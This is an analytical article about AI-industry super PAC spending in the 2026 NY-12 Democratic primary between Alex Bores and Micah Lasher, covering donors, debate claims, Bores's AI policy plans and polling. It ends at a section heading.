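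The company's employees were under no such limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. The group could spend it for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed lists four more Anthropic employees who gave the network's super PACs a total of $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before the primary. Axios found in the filings that Public First sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter, on top of nearly $10 million that the PAC received from Public First Action.

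In April, Anthropic had also formed a company PAC, AnthroPAC, which collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The large sums for Bores went through super PACs, which have no such cap.

### The other groups

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who co-founded Ripple and is an investor in Anthropic, funded a super PAC called You Can Push Back. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that he gave all but $1,500 of its $3.5 million, nearly all of it before May. By the end of May the group had reported $1.9 million in independent expenditures and just over $1 million in other costs, including $350,000 for a consultant on its field programme. It then bought $778,768 of television advertising in early June.

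Larsen told the Associated Press that he had acted because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. His group, You Can Push Back, may have been less open in its methods than in its filings. The Verge's *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* reports that Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, with evidence pointing to the group. It declined to comment.

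Dream NYC was much smaller. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, had given $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Another $100,000 came from an employee of Jane Street, a trading firm.

Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, was a project of unions and progressive groups. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reported that its funders included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and individual technology workers. On 18 June, Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on two videos for Bores, one of which said that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat.

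| Group | Main known source of money | Amount for Bores | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action; the Public First super PAC | About $13.2 million | Employees gave at least $3.15 million to the network; the company says its own gifts were not for elections |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | $3.5 million given, including running costs | Larsen is an investor |
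| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler | $581,549 by 4 June | Ziegler is an employee |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions, progressive groups, technology workers | $250,000 on its first ads | None known |

Pro-safety super PACs spent about $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, according to the Fortune story *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan* (Rogelberg, 2026). The total for Bores could be somewhat higher. By December, Transformer was reporting that Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had spent $15.03 million for him, so the network's figure of $21 million may be close.

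Employees of Anthropic gave these groups roughly $3.4 million, and Larsen gave $3.5 million. Those gifts make up a little over a third of the $19 million, although some of the employees' money may have gone to other races. Most of the rest came through Public First Action, whose donors are largely unknown. Vlasto was right that people with a financial stake in Anthropic funded a large part of the support for Bores, and that even more of it came from dark money. But there is no record of "direct" investments by the company, and teachers' unions did not need Anthropic's direction to back a candidate. You Can Push Back and Dream NYC also named their donors, so "dark-money super PACs" describes them poorly.

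His statement about the launch is also partly true. Employees of AI companies did give to Bores's own campaign early on, within the ordinary limits, but not all of them worked for Anthropic. Transformer lists $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was paying for the ads against Bores.

Anyone who counts the employees' donations as Anthropic's money should also count the Brockmans' donations to Leading the Future as OpenAI's. The Brockmans gave far more to that network than Amodei gave to Public First, though OpenAI staff dispute that it speaks for the company. Bores and his supporters often described his opponents as OpenAI, so they had weak grounds to object when Vlasto described them as Anthropic.

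### Who moved first

Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025, and Think Big aired its first ad in December. When Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race in February with $450,000, Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Dream NYC was also active early in the year but had spent only $175,174 by the end of March.

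The support then stalled. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had still spent only about $470,000 on Bores by mid-April. The $1.9 million from Larsen's group brought known spending for Bores to about $2.5 million by the end of April, almost exactly what Think Big had spent against him. Politico reported on 19 May that the groups supporting him were spending more in total than Think Big.

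Think Big nearly caught up in June. White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* found outside spending almost level, with $6.47 million for Bores and about $6.3 million against him. The gap then widened. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported spending $3.94 million for Bores as of 9 June, and it spent about $9 million more in the last two weeks of the campaign, roughly 70% of its total spending on him.

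| Date in 2026 | Spent for Bores | Spent against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | First $450,000 from Jobs and Democracy PAC | $1.1 million |
| End of April | About $2.5 million | A little over $2.4 million |
| 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Soon afterwards | $6.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Mid-June | More than $10 million | $7.6 million |
| Final | About $19 million | About $8 million |

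The claim that Anthropic and its allies started the spending war is false. Leading the Future's super PAC was running ads two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC spent anything on Bores, and the Associated Press reported that Public First was created explicitly to counter Leading the Future. For most of the race, spending for Bores grew in response to spending against him, although by the end it was more than twice as large.

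Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the network's argument better. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's role in state AI legislation, and that without that role none of this would necessarily have happened. Anthropic had cautiously supported an amended version of California's SB 1047 in 2024, and later endorsed other Californian AI rules. His point is fair about the wider dispute, but lobbying for a bill is different from spending money to end a legislator's career. Anthropic was also hardly behind the RAISE Act, since its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly complained about the bill's definitions.

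The timing also weakens the charge that Bores was "bought and sold", since the legislature had passed the RAISE Act eight months before Anthropic announced its gift. To support the charge, Think Big needed to show that he changed a position or did the company a favour after the money arrived. The published accounts of the ad include neither, so the charge is unsupported.

A voter could still have worried about how Bores would act in Congress. If elected, he would know who had paid for the $13 million of advertising that supported him, and he might want the same help two years later. Congress was considering laws that would apply directly to Anthropic. Bores could not stop a super PAC from supporting him, but he could have said more about how he would treat the companies whose staff were paying for the ads.

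### What his rivals said at the debates

His opponents in the primary repeated the charge. On 4 June the TV station PIX11 hosted a debate with Bores, Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway. The first question was how they would protect jobs from AI, and Lasher used it to attack Bores within seconds. According to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026), Lasher said he was the only candidate on the stage who had been "standing up to Big Tech for more than a decade" and had no big AI company backing him.

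Lasher accused Bores of telling voters "half the story". He agreed that it was bad for one AI company to spend millions against Bores, Izaguirre reported for the Associated Press, but said Bores kept quiet about Anthropic, "which is spending a million dollars to elect him", and about a crypto billionaire spending $3.5 million. The $3.5 million matches Larsen's filing. The million dollars attributed to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the record, since Anthropic said it was spending nothing on elections and Jobs and Democracy PAC had already spent about $3 million. Lasher also pointed to an "A" rating that a pro-crypto group had given Bores. He congratulated Bores on "perpetrating a fraud on the voters" when he spoke to reporters afterwards.

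Schlossberg said the most important question was whether regulators were "disinterested" or beholden to the industry. He called Bores's proposed AI rules "a dream come true" for technology companies, saying the rules would give the companies too much control. He also brought up Palantir, as Think Big had for months. At another debate he told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

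Bores mostly replied by attacking the source of the claims. "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" he asked, and said "Trump disinformation" was now coming from inside the party. He also argued that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. He repeated that he had quit Palantir over its work for ICE and had put his morals ahead of his career.

These were weak answers to the point about money. Larsen's $3.5 million was real, no matter who mentioned it, and the claim that OpenAI would welcome a Lasher victory left out his support for the same AI law. Bores gave a better answer in a statement to the Associated Press later in June. He said that teachers, tech workers, AI safety advocates and progressive activists had united on one side, and that the contest was "one ideology versus another", not one company against another. Carson similarly called it a fight between two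 philosophical movements, but he was franker about the money, saying, "All of them have wealthy supporters."

Conway did not join in. He told the audience it was a shame that Democrats were sometimes too good at forming a circular firing squad, and he saw the argument as a distraction from removing Trump from office. City & State reported that he called the other candidates' policy proposals "great" but pointless while Trump was president.

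The four candidates disagreed less about AI policy than about each other's donors. Bores proposed a "token tax" on the use of AI (tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and public ownership stakes in AI companies, according to West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026). Schlossberg wanted workers to own a share of the AI systems that they had helped train and that then replaced them, and he wanted data centres to provide their own renewable energy. Conway suggested taxing companies that replaced jobs with AI. When the moderators asked when they had last used AI, all four said fairly recently.

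Goldiner reported in *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI* that Lasher returned to the subject at a debate on the cable channel Spectrum, telling Bores, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir." Bores answered that he had been leading the fight to regulate AI while Congress was "missing the boat".

Lasher's phrase "half the story" fairly described how Bores presented the race. On 16 June, in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an article for The Nation, Bores (2026) described the spending against him at length but did not mention the groups that had by then spent more to support him. He also wrote that "the only answer to organized money is organized people", although a great deal of organised money was supporting him. The American Prospect, which was sympathetic to him, did report that wealthy AI figures were also on his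 side.

"Fraud" was an exaggeration, because anyone could look up the spending in federal filings and many newspapers had reported it. Lasher also left out that outside groups had spent more than $7.5 million to help him by the time of the debate.

### Was the law "a dream come true" for big companies?

It is not entirely clear which of Bores's rules Schlossberg meant. If he meant the ideas Bores put forward that evening, the charge makes little sense, because a tax on AI use and public stakes in AI companies would both cost the industry money. The charge is more worth examining as a criticism of the RAISE Act.

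Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and small competitors can't, but this helps them only if the rules apply to those competitors. The RAISE Act's full duties fall only on the largest frontier developers, defined by training spending in the June bill and by revenue in the amended law. Smaller frontier developers have a few light duties, and a start-up with billions from investors but few sales escapes most of the amended law. The thresholds therefore favour challengers, if they favour anyone.

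Anthropic used the same feature to defend itself. In February it said that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit and meant more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the New York law fits that description.

More broadly, White criticized both sides. She argued that Anthropic's safety efforts often served to put competitors at a disadvantage, and that two rivals were trying to shape the rules to their own advantage while claiming to defend the public. The law could help Anthropic against its competitors without harming start-ups. Anthropic markets itself as the responsible AI company, so a law that makes every large developer publish its safety plans encourages customers to compare them. It also adds little work for a company that already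 publishes such plans.

But OpenAI and other large developers had also adopted public safety plans, and OpenAI expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it, so it is hard to see what advantage the law would give Anthropic over OpenAI, its main rival. Anthropic's wider programme is more open to White's criticism. In July the company called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for action against competitors that copy its models by distillation. Neither measure is in the RAISE Act, but both would protect Anthropic from Chinese competition, whatever they did for national security. In the same statement, Anthropic also asked for independent evaluations, fines and a way for governments to block dangerous models, all of which would bind it as well.

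Schlossberg's best point is that the rules would leave companies too much control. Each developer still chooses its own safety methods, and the ban on dangerous releases is gone. A company could comply, say so in its marketing, and change little about how it builds AI. That is a reason to think the law is too weak, and Bores himself had wanted a stronger one.

*The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, an opinion piece in Dollars & Sense by a critic of Bores in the district, made a similar attack. It argued that Bores was more libertarian than Lasher, believing that technology innovators also needed protection from government, and that electing him would add "one more big tech booster" to Congress. Think Big, by contrast, had spent six months telling the same voters that he would crush innovation.

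It is false that the law favours large companies over small ones, though arguable that it leaves the large ones with a lot of control. "A dream come true" is a poor description of a bill that parts of the industry had lobbied the governor to change, and that a network of AI investors was spending millions to punish Bores for sponsoring. By the time Schlossberg spoke, however, the law had become one that the biggest developers could accept.

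### Lasher and the two companies

Lasher had co-sponsored the bill, so he could not have used Schlossberg's argument about it. He objected only to who was paying for Bores's ads. His policy was, if anything, harder on the industry in one respect, because he supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Every large AI company, including Anthropic, needs more data centres.

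Carson told the Associated Press before the vote that he wanted Bores to win but that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too", and concluded, "We win either way." That would be an odd attitude for someone trying to put a company's candidate into Congress. It also raises the question of why his group, Public First, was spending so much to beat a candidate he liked. Kovacevich's explanation was that the group wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. The money makes more sense as a reward for what Bores had already done than as payment for a future service to Anthropic.

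Speaking to supporters on primary night, Lasher addressed the "two big AI companies" that he said had taken an unusual interest in the seat. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he said about protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg reported that Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, whom he had beaten.

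## How did Bores use the attacks in his own campaign?

By the time Lasher and Schlossberg criticized Bores over the AI money supporting him, he had spent more than six months telling voters that the AI money opposing him was a reason to vote for him.

Bores began using the attacks in his campaign the week that Leading the Future named him as its first target. Common Dreams reported that he linked to his donation page on X and asked for contributions from anyone who did not want "Trump megadonors writing all tech policy". Bellan reported him saying that when the network threatened to spend millions against him for wanting basic rules on AI, he forwarded the threat to his constituents. In WIRED he thanked the super PAC "for their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation, a joke that City & State repeated in January.

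The joke worked because Moffatt and Vlasto had said publicly that their network was going after Bores over the RAISE Act, so he did not have to prove their motive. When Think Big later ran ads about his old job, he could tell voters that the real subject was AI and point to the network's own statement. Before the first ads appeared, he was already working through the most likely attacks and expected them to have little to do with policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

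At least one ally made the same argument on the first day, 17 November. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, argued in a press release that the attacks strengthened Bores's reputation on AI safety. It also said that the RAISE Act would protect people from dangerous chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives". This is false, because neither version of the act has any provisions about children.

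### What he raised

The attack gave Bores a good reason to ask for money, but it does not explain most of what he raised in 2025. His campaign took in $2.2 million that year, more than any rival's. He raised $1.2 million of that within 24 hours of entering the race, four weeks before the network named him as a target, according to 314 Action, a group that supports scientists running for office. The announcement could have prompted at most the remaining $1 million or so, and some of that presumably arrived before it.

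His campaign also used the attack to defend its sources of money. Almost half of the money came from California, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026). Donors in Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, gave 17% of the total, slightly more than those in all of Manhattan. Lasher raised 68% of his money in Manhattan, and his campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, joked that "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Alyssa Cass, Bores's spokesperson, said "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him and he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it".

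Donors tied to AI safety groups and employees of AI labs had given between a fifth and just over a third of the $2.2 million, depending on how much the two groups overlap, so "ordinary Americans" was a generous description. Cass's claim about the district was better supported. Bores had raised more than $260,000 from addresses there, about as much as his main rivals, so the Californian money came on top of a normal amount of local support.

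### From expert to target

Bores had not planned to run against a super PAC. He opened his launch video with baby monitor footage and said that his three-month-old son was a big part of why he was running, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill* (2025). In an interview just before the network's announcement, he told Tech Brew that the Democrats in the race would probably vote similarly in Congress, so voters should think about which of them had the expertise to introduce bills that would not otherwise happen. Quartz reported that he also tied AI to the cost of living, arguing that technology companies should pay to upgrade the electric grid and make sure that their data centres did not raise household bills.

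His first replies to the network, about his degree, his patents and his years in the industry, kept to this theme of expertise.

In November, Bores had presented himself as a specialist whom Congress lacked, but by late January he was presenting himself as the leader of a popular cause. In a statement about the ICE ad, he said that "AI Goliaths" wanted to take over "our safety, our workforce, and our kids' minds" for profit and power, City & State reported. He warned that "AI oligarchs" had endless resources and called the district "ground zero" for a movement against them. The quoted statement did not mention his qualifications as a specialist.

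The change probably had a practical reason. Much of Bores's expertise came from Palantir, and Think Big had just shown his LinkedIn page in a television ad to connect him with deportations. Any mention of his technology career now risked reminding voters of the ad, but he could talk about who had paid for it without that risk.

Bores made the argument most fully in The Nation on 16 June, a week before the primary. He recalled that Franklin Roosevelt had told a crowd at Madison Square Garden in 1936 that his wealthy opponents were unanimous in their hatred for him, and that he welcomed it. Bores thought Democrats should take the same view, because opposition from concentrated wealth was a sign that "something real is on the line". He called the network's spending "in its way, a credential" and said that he welcomed it too.

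The spending was evidence that the network took Bores seriously, since a super PAC has little reason to spend millions on a candidate it considers harmless. But it was weak evidence if the network mainly wanted to frighten other legislators, as Adam Billen of Encode believed, because it would then have chosen Bores partly for his visibility. The spending was not evidence that his law was good or that he would make a better member of Congress than Lasher. In asking voters to support a candidate because of who opposed him, Bores made much the same mistake as Vlasto, who had asked them to reject a bill because of who supported its author.

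Bores was not entirely comfortable with personal attacks on wealthy opponents. On 7 May Ben Smith of The New York Editorial Board asked him whether Mayor Zohran Mamdani had been wrong to attack the investor Ken Griffin personally in a video about a tax on second homes. Bores said he had not seen the video, but that "generally we should not engage in tonal attacks" and the argument should be about policy. By then he had called his own wealthy opponents oligarchs and the network's leaders liars. He could have replied that they had attacked him first, and nothing in the exchange shows that Griffin had done the same to Mamdani, but he would still have been making an exception to his own principle.

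### The federal AI plan

On 12 February 2026, Bores published a plan for AI legislation in Congress, which Axios summarised in *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*. Most of the plan went well beyond the RAISE Act.

| Subject | What Bores proposed | In the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Age verification and parental consent for AI tools; safety rules for chatbots; guidelines on AI education; a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No |
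| Personal data | A national privacy law; consumer rights over AI and data | No |
| Deepfakes | Penalties for making and spreading malicious ones | No |
| Data centres | No increases in residents' utility rates; private companies pay for grid upgrades | No |
| Jobs | Company reports on job changes caused by AI; tax incentives for training; an "AI dividend" funded by taxing large AI companies | No |
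| Frontier models | Independent safety tests; mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents; common standards with allied countries | Partly: it requires reports of serious incidents but no independent tests |

The plan let Bores talk about AI to people who never think about catastrophic risk. It included proposals relevant to parents, tenants with high electricity bills and office workers worried about their jobs. It also gave him an answer to Think Big's question about who should shape AI safety for children, a subject the RAISE Act did not address.

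Bores's list of proposed rules also strengthened his position on "one smart national policy," because the network said it wanted Congress to set the rules and he was now running for Congress. His demand for independent testing revived an idea he had dropped from the RAISE Act, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he was doing AI companies' bidding.

Such a plan would have been hard to get through Congress. Axios pointed out that Congress had struggled for more than a decade to pass a national privacy law, and Bores would have been a first-term member. He seems to have known the risk of asking for everything at once. He had told Tech Brew that one comprehensive AI bill would be like "one economy bill", and that he would prefer separate bills on subjects such as chatbots and deepfakes.

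In April he expanded the dividend into a separate plan. The government would pay Americans directly if AI meaningfully displaced workers, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in frontier AI companies, and changes to tax rules that reward investment in AI. In a memo, his campaign called the dividend "an insurance policy" and denied that it was a punishment for innovation.

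Bores then used the plan to challenge the industry. AI executives had themselves warned about job losses and floated ideas for sharing their companies' wealth. Bores told Axios that supporting his plan would show they believed what they were saying. This was cleverer than calling them oligarchs, because it used their own predictions against them. The challenge also applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, since both would have had to pay the tax and give up some equity.

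### Ads about the super PAC

Bores's own campaign bought no advertising until 11 May, nearly seven months after he entered the race and six weeks before the primary, according to Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*. The New York media market is the most expensive in the country, and waiting let him save his money for the end. He could wait partly because super PACs were already advertising for him. Another reason, Cass told Nguyen, was that the campaign had expected it to take a lot of work to make voters in the district care about AI regulation, but the network's ads "started doing that work for us" in December.

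During one commercial break in the PIX11 debate on 4 June, three of the five commercials were about Bores, Izaguirre reported. The first, from Think Big, called him "bought and sold". In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores". The third presented him as a champion of the working class. Izaguirre did not say who had paid for the two ads supporting Bores.

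The robotic ad was an apt reply to Think Big. Viewers who had just heard that corporate interests owned Bores now heard an actor or a machine play the super PAC that had made the accusation. They could then imagine that character behind every later attack. When the debate resumed, Bores told the audience that he was nothing like his portrayal in the texts, mailers and TV ads sent out "to demonize me", but that he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors". His phrase matched the ad's, but this does not show coordination, because he had been using "Trump megadonors" in public since November and anyone could have copied it.

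Other supporters used the same approach. Public First's network paid for an ad that accused "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat and praised Bores for standing up to big technology companies. In its video about AI oligarchs and a Trump donor, Guardrails Alliance asked viewers to "send them a message", according to Wimbish.

The lines that reporters quoted from these ads do not explain what the RAISE Act requires, and Think Big had mostly stopped talking about the act by January. So although an AI safety law had set off this very expensive argument, voters in the 12th district mainly heard each side talk about the other's donors.

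### The allies it brought him

Bores wrote in The Nation that a campaign like his could "unite the Democratic Party against a common enemy", and he had some success. People who feared an AI catastrophe supported him from his first day as a candidate, and the attacks gave groups with quite different concerns a reason to join them.

Unions had the most direct interest. Bores promised to support those whose members were most exposed to AI, and his campaign held a "Workers for Bores" day in Hell's Kitchen on 30 May. The teachers' and professors' unions that helped fund Guardrails Alliance could support him because they worried about jobs or disliked billionaires spending money in a Democratic primary, whether or not they believed that AI could kill everyone.

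The left-wing group Our Revolution opens its endorsement, *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*, with the attacks. It writes that technology billionaires are spending millions to stop Bores, and that this "tells you everything you need to know". It lists Medicare for All, public housing and the abolition of ICE further down. The group also credits The New York Times with describing Bores as a candidate "feared by the tech oligarchs". Those words come from the headline of an opinion column, *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (2026), whose writer began by admitting that Think Big's Palantir ad might have made a voter think twice about him.

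Representative Pat Ryan, a Democrat from the Hudson Valley, also backed Bores. The choice between two Assembly members with similar records would normally have mattered little to politicians and groups from outside Manhattan. Bores gave them more reason to take sides by describing the race as a test of whether an industry could drive out a legislator who had regulated it.

Guardrails Alliance shows how far this appeal reached. Its founders registered it with the FEC in May, in the middle of the race, and Wimbish reported that it had raised $5 million by 19 June. It could not match the industry's spending and did not intend to. Instead, it planned to tell voters who already disliked AI where the industry was spending. Adam Green, a board member of its sister nonprofit, told Wimbish he saw this small, well-aimed attack as "the torpedo blowing up the Death Star". The group still had nearly $400,000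 at the end of June, according to Axios.

Some of Bores's support predated the attacks. 314 Action had backed him since his first Assembly race in 2022, when he was a computer scientist running for office.

### What the approach cost him

Bores had told Tech Brew in November that he would talk a lot about infrastructure, the minimum wage, health care and education. By June, the fight over AI had overshadowed other issues. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, wrote that the battle over Bores had drawn more attention than any of the things the main candidates' supporters wanted the race to be about, from continuing Nadler's work to holding Trump to account. A press profile quoted by LittleSis said Bores had "embraced his role as a villain" of the super PAC. ActBlue's *Alex Bores*, a donation page, named only two causes, democracy and AI safety.

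Bores also had policies on other issues. In an interview, journalists from The New York Editorial Board asked him about Israel, military spending and public housing. He proposed letting New York use other states' unused allowances of tax-exempt bonds to build affordable homes, and he wanted stricter human rights checks on military aid to every country. He was less sure about a plan to demolish and rebuild two public housing projects in Chelsea. He liked the plan but doubted that the tenants' vote for it had been fair, and Smith suggested that he was finding a complicated reason to avoid supporting new housing. Voters who cared mainly about rent would have learned more from that exchange than from the quoted lines of any ad for or against him.

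AI was also a difficult issue for Bores to beat Lasher on, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same law. Since both men supported AI rules, Bores could distinguish himself only by his expertise or by the network's opposition to him. Lasher could fairly tell voters who wanted AI regulation that they would get it from him too.

Support from AI-funded groups was a harder problem for Bores. He published his federal plan on the same day that Anthropic announced its $20 million for Public First Action. The timing may have been a coincidence, but from then on he was asking voters to reject AI money while groups with AI money advertised for him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how he had become nationally known as an underdog before "another wing of Silicon Valley rode to Bores' rescue".

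Some opponents of Leading the Future also disliked the spending for Bores. A former venture capitalist wrote in The New York Times' *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can't Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy* that they understood the impulse behind that spending but did not support it, because political spending on that scale was toxic. Even a founder of Guardrails Alliance, which was advertising for Bores, presented the group as a counterweight to the feuding billionaires.

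Bores could have publicly asked the super PACs supporting him to stop, as candidates sometimes do, but he would then have had far less help against Think Big's ads. His campaign mostly avoided the subject. That was understandable in a close race, but it left Lasher free to point out that super PACs were helping Bores too.

### Were his claims about the network accurate?

Bores wrote in The Nation that the network first promised to spend "millions" against him, then clarified three weeks later that it meant at least $10 million. He did not say who gave that figure or where. The pledge is plausible, because the network eventually spent $8 million, according to Fortune (2026). But his campaign repeatedly described the $10 million as money already being spent. Cass did so in February, when Bloomberg Government put actual spending at $1.1 million. The headline of Bores's June article did so too,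 a day before Brown and colleagues reported $7.6 million.

The claim that the network was spending $10 million is therefore exaggerated. In the same article, Bores wrote of "tens of millions of dollars in attack ads" taking out a candidate, which is not true of his own race.

Bores also wrote that the network's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him so that no politician would ever again try to put guardrails on AI. The published passages of their November statement do not contain those words. Many observers thought the network meant to intimidate other legislators, and its decision to announce a first target supports that view. But Bores presented this inference as something the founders had publicly admitted, and he cited no such admission. Brown and colleagues reported that the network said it supported AI regulation, with Congress taking the lead.

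The phrase "Trump megadonors" is much better supported. Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). He and two other donors supplied more than half of the money it raised in the second half of 2025. That report, the best evidence for the phrase, came out in January, about six weeks after Bores first used it. Brown and colleagues also describe Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale as major Trump donors. Andreessen became more important to the network during the race, as he and Ben Horowitz put in another $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

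Bores could accurately tell voters that Trump megadonors were paying for the ads against him, but the label does not fit every donor. Ron Conway, for one, had also given to Governor Hochul. The network was also not an arm of Trump's operation. AlterNet's *'On the wrong side'* reports that its plan to back candidates of both parties infuriated the White House, which feared that the plan would help Democrats win back Congress and disliked Vlasto's past work for Chuck Schumer.

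## Did the advertising change the election or frighten other lawmakers?

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost the primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026 by about four percentage points. In the unofficial count that night, with 94% of ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04% of the vote and Bores had 35.01%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg had 10.79%, Nina Schwalbe 7.09% and George Conway 6.09%. Lasher won the seat in November.

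The election result alone does not show that the ads worked. They could have changed how people in Manhattan voted, made legislators elsewhere less willing to sponsor AI bills, or both.

### What Think Big spent, and when

Think Big spent about $120,000 on its first ad in December 2025. By mid-February it had spent about $1.3 million, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, and by the end of April a little over $2.4 million. On 10 June it reported a total of $6,471,052, and the next day, after paying for another mailing, it reported $6,552,670. The total was $8.15 million by primary day, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). Think Big therefore spent about 70% of the money in the last eight weeks before the primary.

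Reporters gave different totals, mostly because they counted different things. The running total on the FEC's form restarts every January, so the June figures leave out the December ad. The restart may also explain part of a gap in February, when Bloomberg Law put the spending at $1.1 million. Reporters rounded the final sum to $8 million, $8.1 million or $8.15 million.

Totals for the whole race vary more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million, but only from the Leading the Future and Public First networks. The total is $27 million or more in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and in Nguyen's count, because both include the other super PACs that supported Bores, such as Chris Larsen's.

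These figures exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Including that money, outside groups spent at least $37 million on the race.

### The polls

Few polls of the race were released, and several were internal polls, which campaigns and their allies pay for and usually release only when the results favor them. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), for example, was a memo promoting Conway as a strong second. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) put Bores second. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First Action, which was backing Bores, shared a poll that had him in first place. *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* reported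 that in May, Conway's campaign and a super PAC supporting Bores each had a poll showing Bores narrowly ahead.

Two polls came from organisations unaffiliated with any candidate. Emerson College Polling (2026) ran one for the TV station PIX11. The other was for AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, and the Siena Research Institute collected the data.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
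|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GQR (internal; memo promotes Conway) | 500 likely voters | 11% | 11% | In first place | 16% | Largest group |
| March 2026 | Hart Research Associates (sponsor unknown) | Not reported | 14% | 19% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Spring 2026 | Public First Action (internal; supports Bores) | Not reported | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% | Not reported |
| Mid-May 2026 | Conway's campaign (internal) | Not reported | Not reported | Narrowly ahead | Not reported | Not reported | "Significant" share |
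| Mid-May 2026 | Super PAC supporting Bores (internal) | Not reported | Not reported | Narrowly ahead | Not reported | Not reported | "Significant" share |
| 16–17 May 2026 | Emerson College Polling for PIX11 (public) | 425 likely voters | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| 27 May–1 June 2026 | Siena for AARP (public) | 416 registered Democrats aged 50 and over | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| 23 June 2026 | Election-night count | | 39% | 35% | 11% | 6% | |

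Emerson's margin of error was 4.8 points, so Lasher's two-point lead amounted to a tie. Representative Dan Goldman was far behind in a companion poll of the neighbouring 10th district, and Jewish Insider (2026) reported that his aide accused Emerson of assuming an unrealistically high turnout like the one for Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Goldman then lost by more than 30 points, a result much like that poll's, so there is no strong reason to distrust the Bores poll.

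The AARP poll gave Lasher an 11-point lead among people aged 50 and over. Lasher won by four points overall, so Bores probably did better with younger voters, gained ground in June, or both. Bores's campaign seems to have known where it was weak, because it asked supporters to get its message to older people, especially women over 55. In the Emerson poll, Lasher led among women by 24% to 15%, while Bores led among men by 27% to 19%.

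### Whether the ads cost him the seat

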